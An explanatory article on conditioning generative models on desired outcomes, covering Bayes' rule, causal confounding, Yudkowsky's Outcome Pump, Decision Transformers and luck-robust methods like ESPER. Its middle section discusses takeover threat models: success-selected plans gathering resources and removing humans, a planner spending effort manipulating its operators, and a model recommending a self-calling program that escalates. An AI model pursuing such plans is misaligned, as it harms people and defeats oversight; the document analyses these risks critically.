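# Conditioning generative models on desired outcomes: how it differs from forecasting, and what can go wrong

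## Three questions one can put to a predictive model

A predictive model is a computer system that has learned to assign probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or next year's crash figures for a town. Most people who use one want a forecast. In outcome conditioning, the user instead tells the model that a desired result has already happened and has it fill in what led there. The answer looks much like a plan, even though nobody trained the model to plan. Researchers have used the technique to play games, move robots and improve language models. The ways it goes wrong depend on exactly what the user asked for.

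### Prediction, sampling and prompts

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a language model that continues the words "So long and thanks for" from a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. These probabilities are its prediction. To write text, a program picks one of the four words at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and computes new probabilities for the next word. This is called sampling. Predictive models are also called generative models because they can produce new text this way. A model's base distribution is the set of probabilities it starts from, before anyone imposes a result on it.

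A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. In probability terms, the model is conditioned on the prompt, which rules out every text that doesn't begin with it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Many tasks can be posed this way. To classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin prompt the model with a sentence about the remark's sentiment that stops just before the answer, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

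The chat assistants most people know have had further training, first on instructions with good answers and then on human preferences between answers. Earlier assistants relied on the prompt alone. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers gave a plain predictor a transcript in which an assistant behaves helpfully, so that a helpful reply became the most probable continuation. They think the later training mostly refines a character the model could already predict, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

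A condition can concern a later event as well as the beginning of the story. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which treats language models as predictors of the world behind the text, gives the example of buried treasure in Toronto. If we know that we will find it tomorrow, then it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Outcome conditioning depends on this kind of inference from a later fact to the earlier ones that would explain it, even though causes run forward in time.

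### A town that wants fewer road deaths

In an invented example, a town wants to cut its road deaths by a fifth within three years, and it has a model trained on the records of many similar towns. In those records, 60% of towns lowered their speed limits, and 20% of these reached the target. Another 10% rebuilt a dangerous junction, and 60% of these reached it. The remaining 30% did nothing, and 5% of these reached it anyway. For a thousand towns, the figures are as follows.

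| Measure | Towns | Successes | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits | 600 | 120 | 20% | 61.5% |
| Rebuild a junction | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30.8% |
| Do nothing | 300 | 15 | 5% | 7.7% |
| All towns | 1,000 | 195 | 19.5% | 100% |

The simplest question is how likely the town is to reach its target with no conditions imposed, and the answer is a forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) defines its subject as a scored prediction about something not yet observed that can later be checked against what happened. Here the forecast is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.195, or 19.5%. It includes the model's estimate of what the council will do.

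An action-conditioned forecast removes that guess. The user names a measure and asks how likely success is if the town adopts it, which gives the 20%, 60% and 5% in the table. The model only makes the predictions, and somebody then compares the three numbers and picks the largest. Robots already work like this. In *Grounded World Model* (2026), a program considers twelve candidate movements, predicts the future that would follow each, and scores those futures against an instruction in ordinary language. When the researchers removed the prediction step and scored the candidates directly, success on test tasks dropped to 9%, about what picking one of the twelve at random would achieve. The instruction concerned where a cube should end up, and only the predicted future showed the cube's new position.

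Outcome conditioning runs the other way. The user fixes success as though it had already happened and asks which measure the town took. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its derivation is short. The probability that a town takes a certain action and also succeeds can be written in two ways:

P(action) × P(outcome | action) = P(outcome) × P(action | outcome)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing both sides by P(outcome), which is the plain forecast, leaves

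P(action | outcome) = P(action) × P(outcome | action) / P(outcome)

The divisor is 19.5% for every action, so P(action | outcome) is proportional to P(action) times P(outcome | action). The first factor, called the prior, comes from the base distribution. The second is the action-conditioned forecast. For rebuilding a junction, the result is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.195, or 30.8%. This matches the count from the thousand towns, where 60 of the 195 successful towns rebuilt a junction.

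So the outcome-conditioned answer mixes how common an action is with how well it works. A town that draws a measure at random from the last column and carries it out succeeds about 31% of the time, which is better than the 19.5% it started from but only about half of the 60% it would get by always rebuilding. A town that takes the single most probable answer does worse than one that draws at random. That answer is to lower speed limits, which works 20% of the time and is common among successful towns mainly because it is common among all towns.

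The useful information can still be recovered. Dividing each action's share of successes by its share of all towns cancels the effect of popularity. This gives about 3.1 for the junction, 1.03 for the speed limits and 0.26 for doing nothing, which ranks the actions in the same order as their success rates. Alternatively, one can start from a prior that treats all three actions as equally common. Conditioning on success then puts 71% of the probability on the junction, and a town acting on a random draw from the resulting distribution succeeds about 47% of the time.

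That second route is close to what control theorists do. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that their methods add a yes-or-no variable for success to the model and condition on "yes", which lets many different futures count as good. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the full derivation with a uniform prior over actions, so that the prior drops out. Levine also notes that one could absorb any other prior into the reward, the number that scores how good each step is. A model whose prior favours common actions therefore behaves as if those actions earned extra reward. A language model's prior is far from uniform because it comes from what people have written.

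A planner is a system whose outputs are selected according to whether they bring about a stated outcome. Does outcome conditioning qualify? In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that planning is a distinct kind of inference, because it maximises over ways of acting where ordinary conditioning takes a weighted average of them. They find that the types of inference usually substituted for planning work well only when chance plays a small part. In the town, planning means taking the largest of 20%, 60% and 5%, regardless of how popular each option is.

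### Seeing an action and taking it

The example assumed that the success rates are causal, meaning that a town which decides to rebuild a junction, for whatever reason, gets the 60% success rate. Records do not guarantee this. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares reading a barometer with setting one by hand. An ordinary reading is evidence about a coming storm, but a reading set by hand is evidence only that someone set it. Bayes' rule treats the two alike if it is applied only to the needle's position. Pearl therefore writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after seeing x and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after making x happen. The two are equal when whatever led to the action affects the outcome only through the action.

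Road engineers often run into this problem. Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, warn that if the bends with chevron signs also have the worst roadside hazards, and the data leave out the hazards, the signs can appear to be linked to more crashes. The error can also make a measure look more effective than it is. The US Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) examined 13 Minnesota junctions with new traffic signals. A conventional comparison put the fall in injury accidents at 38%. But authorities tend to treat a site after an unusually bad spell, and such spells tend to end by themselves. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 23%, with a margin of error that ran from a 43% fall to a 5% rise. If the towns in the example rebuilt junctions after unusually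 bad years, some of their 60% is recovery that would have happened anyway.

People disagree about how much this should worry those who act on forecasts. The debate is mainly about prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A conditional market cancels all bets unless some decision goes ahead. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the price in such a market reflects what to expect on seeing that the decision was made, not what making it would cause. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by such markets, thinks the problem is manageable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*,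 he argues that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price and the decision then responds to that information. He says that letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of decisions, or making some decisions at random would remove the bias.

Hanson's remedies seem sound for designing a market. They help less with a model trained on old records, because those decisions have already been made and most were not randomised. Unless its builders correct for this, such a model learns how likely outcomes are given that a decision was observed.

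A model's predictions can also be wrong when the model supplies the action itself. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the records omit what the expert was told. In those records, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model is conditioned on finding the prize and asked which box to open, it gives each box 50%. Whichever box it then picks, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is a half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model has treated its own random pick as evidence about where the prize was.

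Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in Pearl's sense, and its observations as ordinary evidence. With that change, the prediction falls back to a half. The calculation requires knowing what causes what, which may be impossible to learn from the records alone. Goals raise the same problem, because choosing a goal and then conditioning on it can give the model false information about hidden facts. This does less harm when the model's observations are rich enough to reveal those facts. In the road example, the towns that rebuilt a junction may have known from a survey where people were being killed. A council that picks a junction without that information should not expect their 60%.

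### Decisions one after another

The town made one decision, but most systems that use outcome conditioning make many in a row. The terms for describing such sequences of decisions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The towns' habit of choosing 60%, 10% and 30% is a policy for a single situation, and 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7% is another policy for the same situation. If a council voted every January after seeing the past year's crashes, its policy would need a separate set of percentages for each possible crash figure. A trajectory is a recorded or generated sequence of situations, actions and rewards, such as ten years of crash figures and votes in one town. The return is the total reward over the trajectory, such as the number of lives saved over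 the ten years.

Outcome conditioning comes in two common forms. In return conditioning, one chooses a return, such as forty lives saved, and asks the model for actions that go with it. In success conditioning, the chosen outcome is a yes-or-no result. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the success-conditioned policy as the probability that the old policy took an action in a given situation, given that the trajectory went on to succeed. This is the town's calculation repeated at every step, and Russo summarizes the idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

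Applying that to whole trajectories causes a problem in a stochastic environment, where the same action can lead to different results by chance. The successful trajectories contain good luck as well as good decisions. Some towns hit their target because they had three mild winters. As Russo points out, a new policy can copy those councils' votes but not their luck. The problem doesn't arise in writing text, because choosing a word always adds that word to the page.

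Even in the town, there is therefore no single answer to whether conditioning on an outcome makes a predictor a planner. Conditioning raised the success rate from 19.5% to 31%, but 60% was available. For a real system, the answer depends on its prior, how much chance there is in its surroundings, and what its records leave out. These factors also affect when the method fails. Conditioning carries a risk that forecasting does not. A bad forecast can mislead a council, but the council still has to think of an action and decide to take it. An outcome-conditioned model proposes the action as well, and it may propose any route that ends in the stated result, including changing which deaths the town counts as road deaths.

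## The Outcome Pump: a thought experiment about wishing for a future

The idea that a stated result can come about in a terrible way is older than language models, and one well-known illustration of it doesn't involve AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes a man in a wheelchair outside a burning building. His elderly mother is inside, and nobody is close enough to hear him shout. In his pocket he has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen result occurs. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a wish leaves out most of what the person making it cares about.

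### A device that only resets time

The simplest use of the pump is with a coin. The user connects it to a sensor, sets it to reset time until the coin lands heads, flips the coin and sees heads. The pump can also work by degrees. Suppose the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads then survives one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. For any future, the rule is

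P(future | no reset) is proportional to P(future) × (1 − reset probability)

This has the same form as the calculation for the town. The first factor is the base distribution, which here is how likely each future is under physics alone. The second factor measures how well a future fits the wish.

Because the pump doesn't accept input in English, the man holds up a photograph so that its scanners can identify his mother, then makes the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air, quickly away from the centre.

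The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. For every wish, pressing the button makes a reset nearly certain, which is supposed to rule out results that would upset the user. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. The safeguard depends only on whether the button is pressed, so it doesn't rule out this result.

The pump fits the definition of a planner given earlier, because its output depends on whether the stated outcome occurs. Yet it does no thinking and has no goals or beliefs, so it doesn't want the mother dead or know that she is a person.

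### Ten explosions for every rescue

Some invented numbers show why an explosion is a likely result of the wish. Suppose that, with nobody interfering, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rescued and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. We can simplify the wish to whether she is out of the building within a few minutes. Of 10,000 possible futures, one contains a rescue, ten contain an explosion, and in the other 9,989 she is still inside. The pump discards those 9,989. Ten of the remaining eleven, or about 91%, contain an explosion.

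The explosion was ten times as likely as the rescue before anyone made a wish. Conditioning kept that ratio and removed the futures in which neither happened.

The man's actual wish was worse than this, because it made a reset less likely the further away she ended up. If the reset probability is 99.9% when a rescue leaves her across the street and 99% when an explosion throws her further, the explosion is ten times as likely to avoid a reset. That raises the odds against a rescue from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. Unlike a yes-or-no wish, a graded wish favours extreme results, although it doesn't always produce the most extreme one.

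A forecast of the same fire would use the same starting probabilities without changing them. The man would learn that his mother will almost certainly still be inside, and that an explosion is ten times as likely as a rescue. This would be useful, since he could ring the gas company. A forecaster who doesn't know about the gas main will get the forecast wrong without making an explosion any more likely, whereas the pump makes an explosion likely whether or not anyone knows about the main.

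Some readers have objected, reasonably, that in real fires people come out alive far more often than explosions throw them out. If firefighters were already at the door and the chance of a rescue were one in two, there would be 500 rescues for every explosion, and the yes-or-no wish would be fairly safe. Yudkowsky's line that "No wish is safe" is too strong for wishes like that. But the man used the pump because no firefighters were coming. People tend to wish for things they don't expect to get otherwise, and in those cases the ordinary route is already unlikely.

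### Why more clauses don't finish the job

Forbidding explosions does not fix the wish. In the story, the man adds a near-certain reset for any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume, and his mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Suppose a fatal fall has a chance of 1 in 2,000. The 10,000 futures then contain ten explosions, five falls and one rescue, so a rescue makes up one in sixteen of the futures that satisfy the original wish. Forbidding explosions raises that share to one in six, but she still dies in the other five cases, because the probability of an explosion is redistributed among the remaining futures in proportion to their original probabilities. The man can forbid falls too, but each clause he adds also increases the share of any failure he hasn't thought of.

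Yudkowsky suggests that people miss so many of these failures because a person asked to help would never consider blowing up the building, which makes the request sound safer than it is. He compares this to a mistake made by some early biologists, who considered only the solutions they would have used themselves and so expected natural selection in favour of small groups to produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When researchers imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females.

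Naming what one wants works better than listing what one fears. If the man had wished for his mother to be alive an hour later, he would have ruled out her death by explosion or fall, as well as by accidents he had never imagined. Yudkowsky similarly observes that the man wanted her to live but asked for distance. But he also wanted her unburnt and not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a bystander. After many such cases, Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

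That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. An incomplete wish can still work if nearly all the probable ways of satisfying it are acceptable. How much the user must spell out depends on the base distribution. Physics provides an unusually bad one because it gives no extra weight to futures that people would like.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the story is about the complexity of human values and was never meant to show that an advanced AI would fail to understand them. Similarly, a system conditioned on an outcome might know that the man wants his mother alive, but that knowledge changes the result only if it is included in the condition or affects what the system would have produced without the condition.

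### From futures to written plans

A written plan can also be selected by its result, without a time machine. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, considers a plan drawn at random from every plan that anyone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve "some superhumanly ambitious technological goal", such as a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger writes that pressing a button to execute the plan would "kill all humans, with very high probability".

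Bensinger gives several reasons. Success at something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that are enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work, whatever its goal, if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Those resources include human bodies and the food, air and water they need, and the threats include people who might build a rival system. These reasons apply no matter who wrote the plan, so Bensinger locates the danger in the task itself.

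This is outcome conditioning with a prior based on the length of plans. The argument applies only when all we know about a plan is that it would succeed. If we also know where the plan came from, we are conditioning on more than its success. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems, but he thinks such systems are closer to random plans, in the ways that matter, than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A commenter on Bensinger's essay saw "a significant distance" between the formal statement and the conclusions he draws. That criticism seems right, because the statement could be true of random plans without being much evidence about the plans a particular machine would write.

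In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a written discussion from September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the possibility that writing a plan is much safer than carrying it out. Yudkowsky had suggested thinking of a machine that maximises paperclips as a kind of malfunctioning time machine, with no mind, whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognised this as the Outcome Pump and asked about a system that only writes down plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked in reply how the system selects the plans. He argued that if it designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the design goes straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email first.

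Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this could be noticeably less dangerous, but said someone could feed it the real situation without changing anything else. Ngo also suggested that training might make a system put nearly all its effort into the problem itself and very little into manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. They did not settle how far training could reduce that share.

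*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a language model that has no wants, keeps no memories and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

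The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac writes that if the user had run it, it might have crashed or placed many orders. In the worst case, copies of the program improve one another until they form a system devoted to paperclips. Veedrac argues that this could happen without anything in the model wanting to become such a system, because training had made the model good at producing answers that work, and a program that keeps trying things is an effective answer. A rule against the model calling itself wouldn't help much, since the model could recommend calling another one.

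Veedrac points out that Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump searches over futures, whereas the model in this story just produces a good answer, and any searching happens during its training or after somebody runs its code. That makes the story closer to real language models, but Veedrac stipulated part of the result by deciding that the better answer would be the program, when a text predictor might as easily have recommended a wholesaler. A commenter complained that the post takes a high-level intuition and phrases it as an argument. The story shows that a system with no goals could write a program that pursues one, but it gives no reason to think this is the likely answer.

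### When the base distribution is human writing

The probability of such an answer depends on what the model would have written anyway. This base distribution comes from human writing, in which people usually escape burning buildings by stairs or ladders, or with the help of firefighters, and are rarely flung to safety by explosions. A model told that the mother got out, and asked how, will most probably describe an ordinary rescue. The prompt doesn't have to rule out explosions, because the people who wrote the training text mostly shared the man's preferences.

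Bensinger replies to this kind of reassurance that a system needn't be human to model humans, any more than it needs to be a cloud to model clouds. This is a fair warning about what might be happening inside the system. But an accurate model of human plans will still produce human plans wherever people have plans that work, and the problems start where people have no such plans.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a model would write is strange and dangerous, and the rest are ordinary. The table shows the effect of conditioning on success for three invented goals.

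| Goal | Ordinary plans that work | Strange plans that work | Strange plans among all that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People achieve it routinely | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People achieve it rarely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nobody has come close | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 10 in 11 |

The human prior works well for the first two goals. It fails only when strange plans succeed more than a million times as often as ordinary ones, which cancels their rarity. That happens with the hardest goal, so conditioning on it has the same problem as the man's wish to the pump.

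The last row, however, assumes that the model can tell which plans would really work. A prompt stating that a plan succeeded doesn't give it that ability. For a goal nobody has reached, the most likely continuation might be science fiction or a sensible-sounding proposal that would fail, which would be safe enough but useless. The danger arises when the text is tied more closely to real success, for example because developers trained the model on results or checked its plans against an accurate simulation. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that hard, novel science pushes developers in this direction, because they have to specify the task by its outcome and the system has to learn facts and skills it lacked. If so, human writing gives people the least protection on the tasks where they most want help.

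People disagree about where the change comes. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Wentworth expects most plans near the top to involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people, even though nobody has yet chosen or carried out any of them. In this view, reading the plans before using one is a weak safeguard, because a reader may not recognise the bad ones and would have to read many to find a good one.

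Ngo responded to the post by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals. He thought the argument clearly failed for beating a chess grandmaster, very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure each time, he wanted to know what made curing cancer one of the dangerous goals. Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why tasks should become dangerous at any particular level of difficulty, and nobody gave him a precise answer.

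If Ngo is right about the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem about prime numbers, then difficulty isn't enough to make a plan dangerous. DaemonicSigil's second factor would explain why. A proof is complete once it is written down, and its success doesn't depend on how suppliers, patients or rivals respond.

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, pointed out in reply to Raemon that nobody can write out a full plan for biological research in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment and would quickly become too large. A plan to cure cancer that is short enough to read therefore has to leave most decisions to someone or something that can respond to the results. In a plan drawn from human writing, a team of scientists usually makes those decisions. In Veedrac's story, a program makes them by calling a language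 model, and reading the program doesn't reveal what the model will decide.

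## Decision Transformers in a gambling game: mistaking luck for skill

In return conditioning, the user specifies a total reward, and the model chooses actions one at a time instead of planning them all in advance. After seeing the result of each action, it picks a next one that is consistent with the requested total. This has worked well in games where a move always has the same effect. Where chance plays a larger part, some of the players in the training data reached the requested score by luck, and the model copies them along with the skilled ones.

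### Asking for a score

Most reinforcement learning programs learn to predict how much reward will follow an action, then pick an action with a high predicted reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The program receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and responds with an action.

The training examples come from the program's past behaviour. If a game character happened to collect 12 points between its 40th move and its 90th, then its 40th move becomes an example of how to collect 12 points in 50 moves. Schmidhuber relabels every pair of moments this way, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. The user can then ask for more than the program has ever achieved, perhaps twice its best total, and hope that the network generalises. A companion paper, *Training Agents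 using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), contains the first experiments. Schmidhuber says a pilot version beat traditional methods on certain hard problems in those experiments.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network is trained on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Each step in a trajectory lists the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, followed by the situation and the action. If a player scores 2, 0 and 3 points on three moves, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

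The return-to-go can be calculated for a recorded game because the game is over, but in a new game the user has to choose the first value. If the user enters 5 and the first action earns 2 points, the program subtracts 2, enters 3 as the next value, and gets another action from the network. This repeats until the game ends.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks across a map of connected locations, where the walker loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. When they set the return to the highest possible value at each location, the model produced the shortest routes, even though it was trained only on random walks.

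Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method that makes deliberately low estimates of the reward that will follow each action and favours the actions with the highest estimates. On four Atari video games, with scores scaled so that a professional player gets 100, the Decision Transformer scored 267 at Breakout against CQL's 211, 106 at Pong against 112, and 15 at Qbert against 104. Both did badly at Seaquest. On simulated walking and running robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 against CQL's 63.9. Chen and colleagues also found that, with plenty of data, imitating the best-scoring trajectories could match or beat more elaborate methods. So a good part of the benefit of specifying a high score may come from picking out the better players.

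Those results are five years old, and return conditioning has become one established technique among several. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives Decision Transformers a chapter, covers many newer variants, and treats the difficulty of combining pieces of different trajectories as the central limitation. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how a user can balance several objectives by setting a target return for each. The title *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) suggests that researchers were still working on guarantees. The original abstract said that a Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions". Russo quotes this line and notes that later work found it wrong in general, particularly where chance is involved.

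### A sure win and two bad bets

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a small game in which the player chooses once among three bets. One always pays 1. The other two sometimes pay out but lose money on average, about 2.5 per play for the milder gamble and about 5 for the worse one. The training records come from a player who chooses at random. The table shows what 900 such plays would look like if the milder gamble is equally likely to pay 1 or lose 6, which fits the averages in the paper.

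| Bet | Plays | Plays that paid exactly 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Milder gamble | 300 | 150 | −2.5 |
| Worse gamble | 300 | 0 | −5 |

Now the user asks for a return of 1. A third of the 450 plays that paid 1 were the milder gamble, so the model takes that gamble a third of the time and the safe bet the rest of the time. Its average payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. Conditioning has greatly improved on the random player's average of about −2.17, but the model still does worse than the safe bet, which pays 1 every time.

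More data makes no difference, because the gamble's share of the plays that paid 1 stays at a third. The records do contain the necessary information. The last column of the table gives action-conditioned forecasts, and anyone who compares them will take the safe bet. Conditioning on the payoff discards that information because it removes the 150 plays in which the milder gamble lost, leaving only plays in which it won.

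Raising the target can make the results worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Only the gamble ever pays 100, so a model conditioned on 100 gambles every time and earns 1 on average. Russo found a similar effect with 100 options, of which 99 paid 0.5 on average with wide swings and one reliably paid about 0.9. When only fairly high payoffs counted as successes, conditioning on success picked out the reliable option. When Russo raised the threshold further, the volatile options were more likely than the reliable one to cross it, and the new policy did worse than choosing at random.

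### Odds that are too kind

Schmidhuber had already noted in 2019 that a program could be "misled by a few lucky past experiences". One of his remedies was to put average rewards into the commands, whereas the Decision Transformer used the rewards that actually occurred.

Levine had already explained the underlying mistake in 2018. When a whole trajectory is conditioned on success, Bayes' rule adjusts the probabilities of both the system's actions and the environment's responses to them. The environment's true probabilities, P(next situation | situation, action), become P(next situation | situation, action, success). The system controls only its own actions, so it can't make the environment follow these new probabilities.

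The effect shows up in how much a risky action seems to be worth. A planner would normally value it by the average of what follows, E[V], where V is the value of wherever the action leads. Exact inference uses log E[exp(V)] instead, and the best outcomes dominate that quantity. For the milder gamble the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5

while exact inference gives

log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.31

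A bet that loses money now looks like a small win. If the player has only this gamble and the safe bet, and starts with no preference, the player takes the gamble 33% of the time under Levine's formula for exact inference. Using the true average in the same formula lowers that to 3%.

Levine says the faulty version assumes that the agent can control chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the real odds. His correction keeps the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change.

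The Outcome Pump really can control chance events. A return-conditioned model produces actions that would suit someone who had a pump, but the person who carries them out doesn't have one.

### Removing luck from the goal

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which goals a conditioned model can be relied on to reach. It assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its records exactly and that the goal occurs in those records at least sometimes. The model then reaches the goal every time if and only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about the environment's chance events. In symbols, at every step,

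P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Here s denotes a situation and a denotes an action. I(τ) is the property of the trajectory τ used as the goal, such as its return, and z is the value the user asks for. If the two sides are equal, the conditioned model faces the same odds as in the successful trajectories and chooses actions with the same probabilities. It therefore reproduces those trajectories, all of which reached the goal.

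A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling game. The milder gamble pays off half the time overall, but it pays off in every game where it is chosen and the return is 1. An early version of the theorem used only the latest situation and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires the whole history. The test is also so strict that a goal the model reaches 95% of the time fails it.

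The method that Paster and colleagues built on this result, called ESPER, changes the goal so that luck can no longer affect it. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups, while another tries to predict the environment's next response from the history and the group label. Training penalises the first network whenever its labels help with that prediction, so the labels lose their information about luck. The labels also have to help predict the player's actions, since otherwise the network could put everything into one group.
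2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer learns from the same records as before, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, the natural groups are the three bets. A win on the milder gamble is now labeled −2.5, so a request for a return of 1 matches only the safe bet.

Paster and colleagues tested this on their gambling game and two harder ones. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The player can win by playing carefully, or can try to stack four pieces in that column and hope the opponent fails to block them. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one who always stacks. In 2048, a sliding puzzle, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a tile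 worth 128. The table gives the best average score each method reached, over three training runs, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Game | ESPER | Return conditioning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The gambling score of −0.02 varied by about 0.24 between runs, so it is consistent with the −0.17 in the calculation. A rough estimate also accounts for the Connect Four score. If stacking works one time in five and careful play always works, about a sixth of the recorded wins come from stacking. A model that copies the winners stacks in a sixth of its games and loses four in five of those. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, it averages about 0.73. In the game 2048, training the return-conditioned model on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve its results.

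The researchers designed these games to expose the flaw, and three runs is not many. On the standard simulated-robot tasks, where almost nothing is random, ESPER and the Decision Transformer scored about the same overall. Most benchmarks at the time also had little randomness, which helps explain why the flaw was easy to miss. ESPER also needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its first stage can be sensitive to settings. Comparing forecasts is the right way to choose a bet, but the forecasts have to be accurate, and in Connect Four CQL did worse than the method that copies lucky players.

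Yang and colleagues object that two very different ways of playing can have the same average return, in which case a model conditioned on that average will mix them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned label for the future rather than a number. The label may contain information about what the player will do, but it must not contain any information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and the chosen action already give. A separate network forecasts the average return for each label. At run time, the program samples many labels and conditions on the one with the highest forecast. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy then earns the forecast return on average, provided the records are representative and the networks have learned without error.

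Dichotomy of Control tests its method with two slot machines. In one version, the better machine pays out 90% of the time, but the recorded player used it for only 10% of plays. The worse machine pays out 10% of the time, and the player used it for the other 90%. Wins therefore come equally often from both machines (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model conditioned on winning uses each half the time and wins half its plays. Dichotomy of Control almost always used the better one. In a second test, a character crossed a frozen lake and often slipped sideways. The methods performed similarly when the recorded player was fairly good, but Dichotomy of Control did better than the others as the recorded play got worse.

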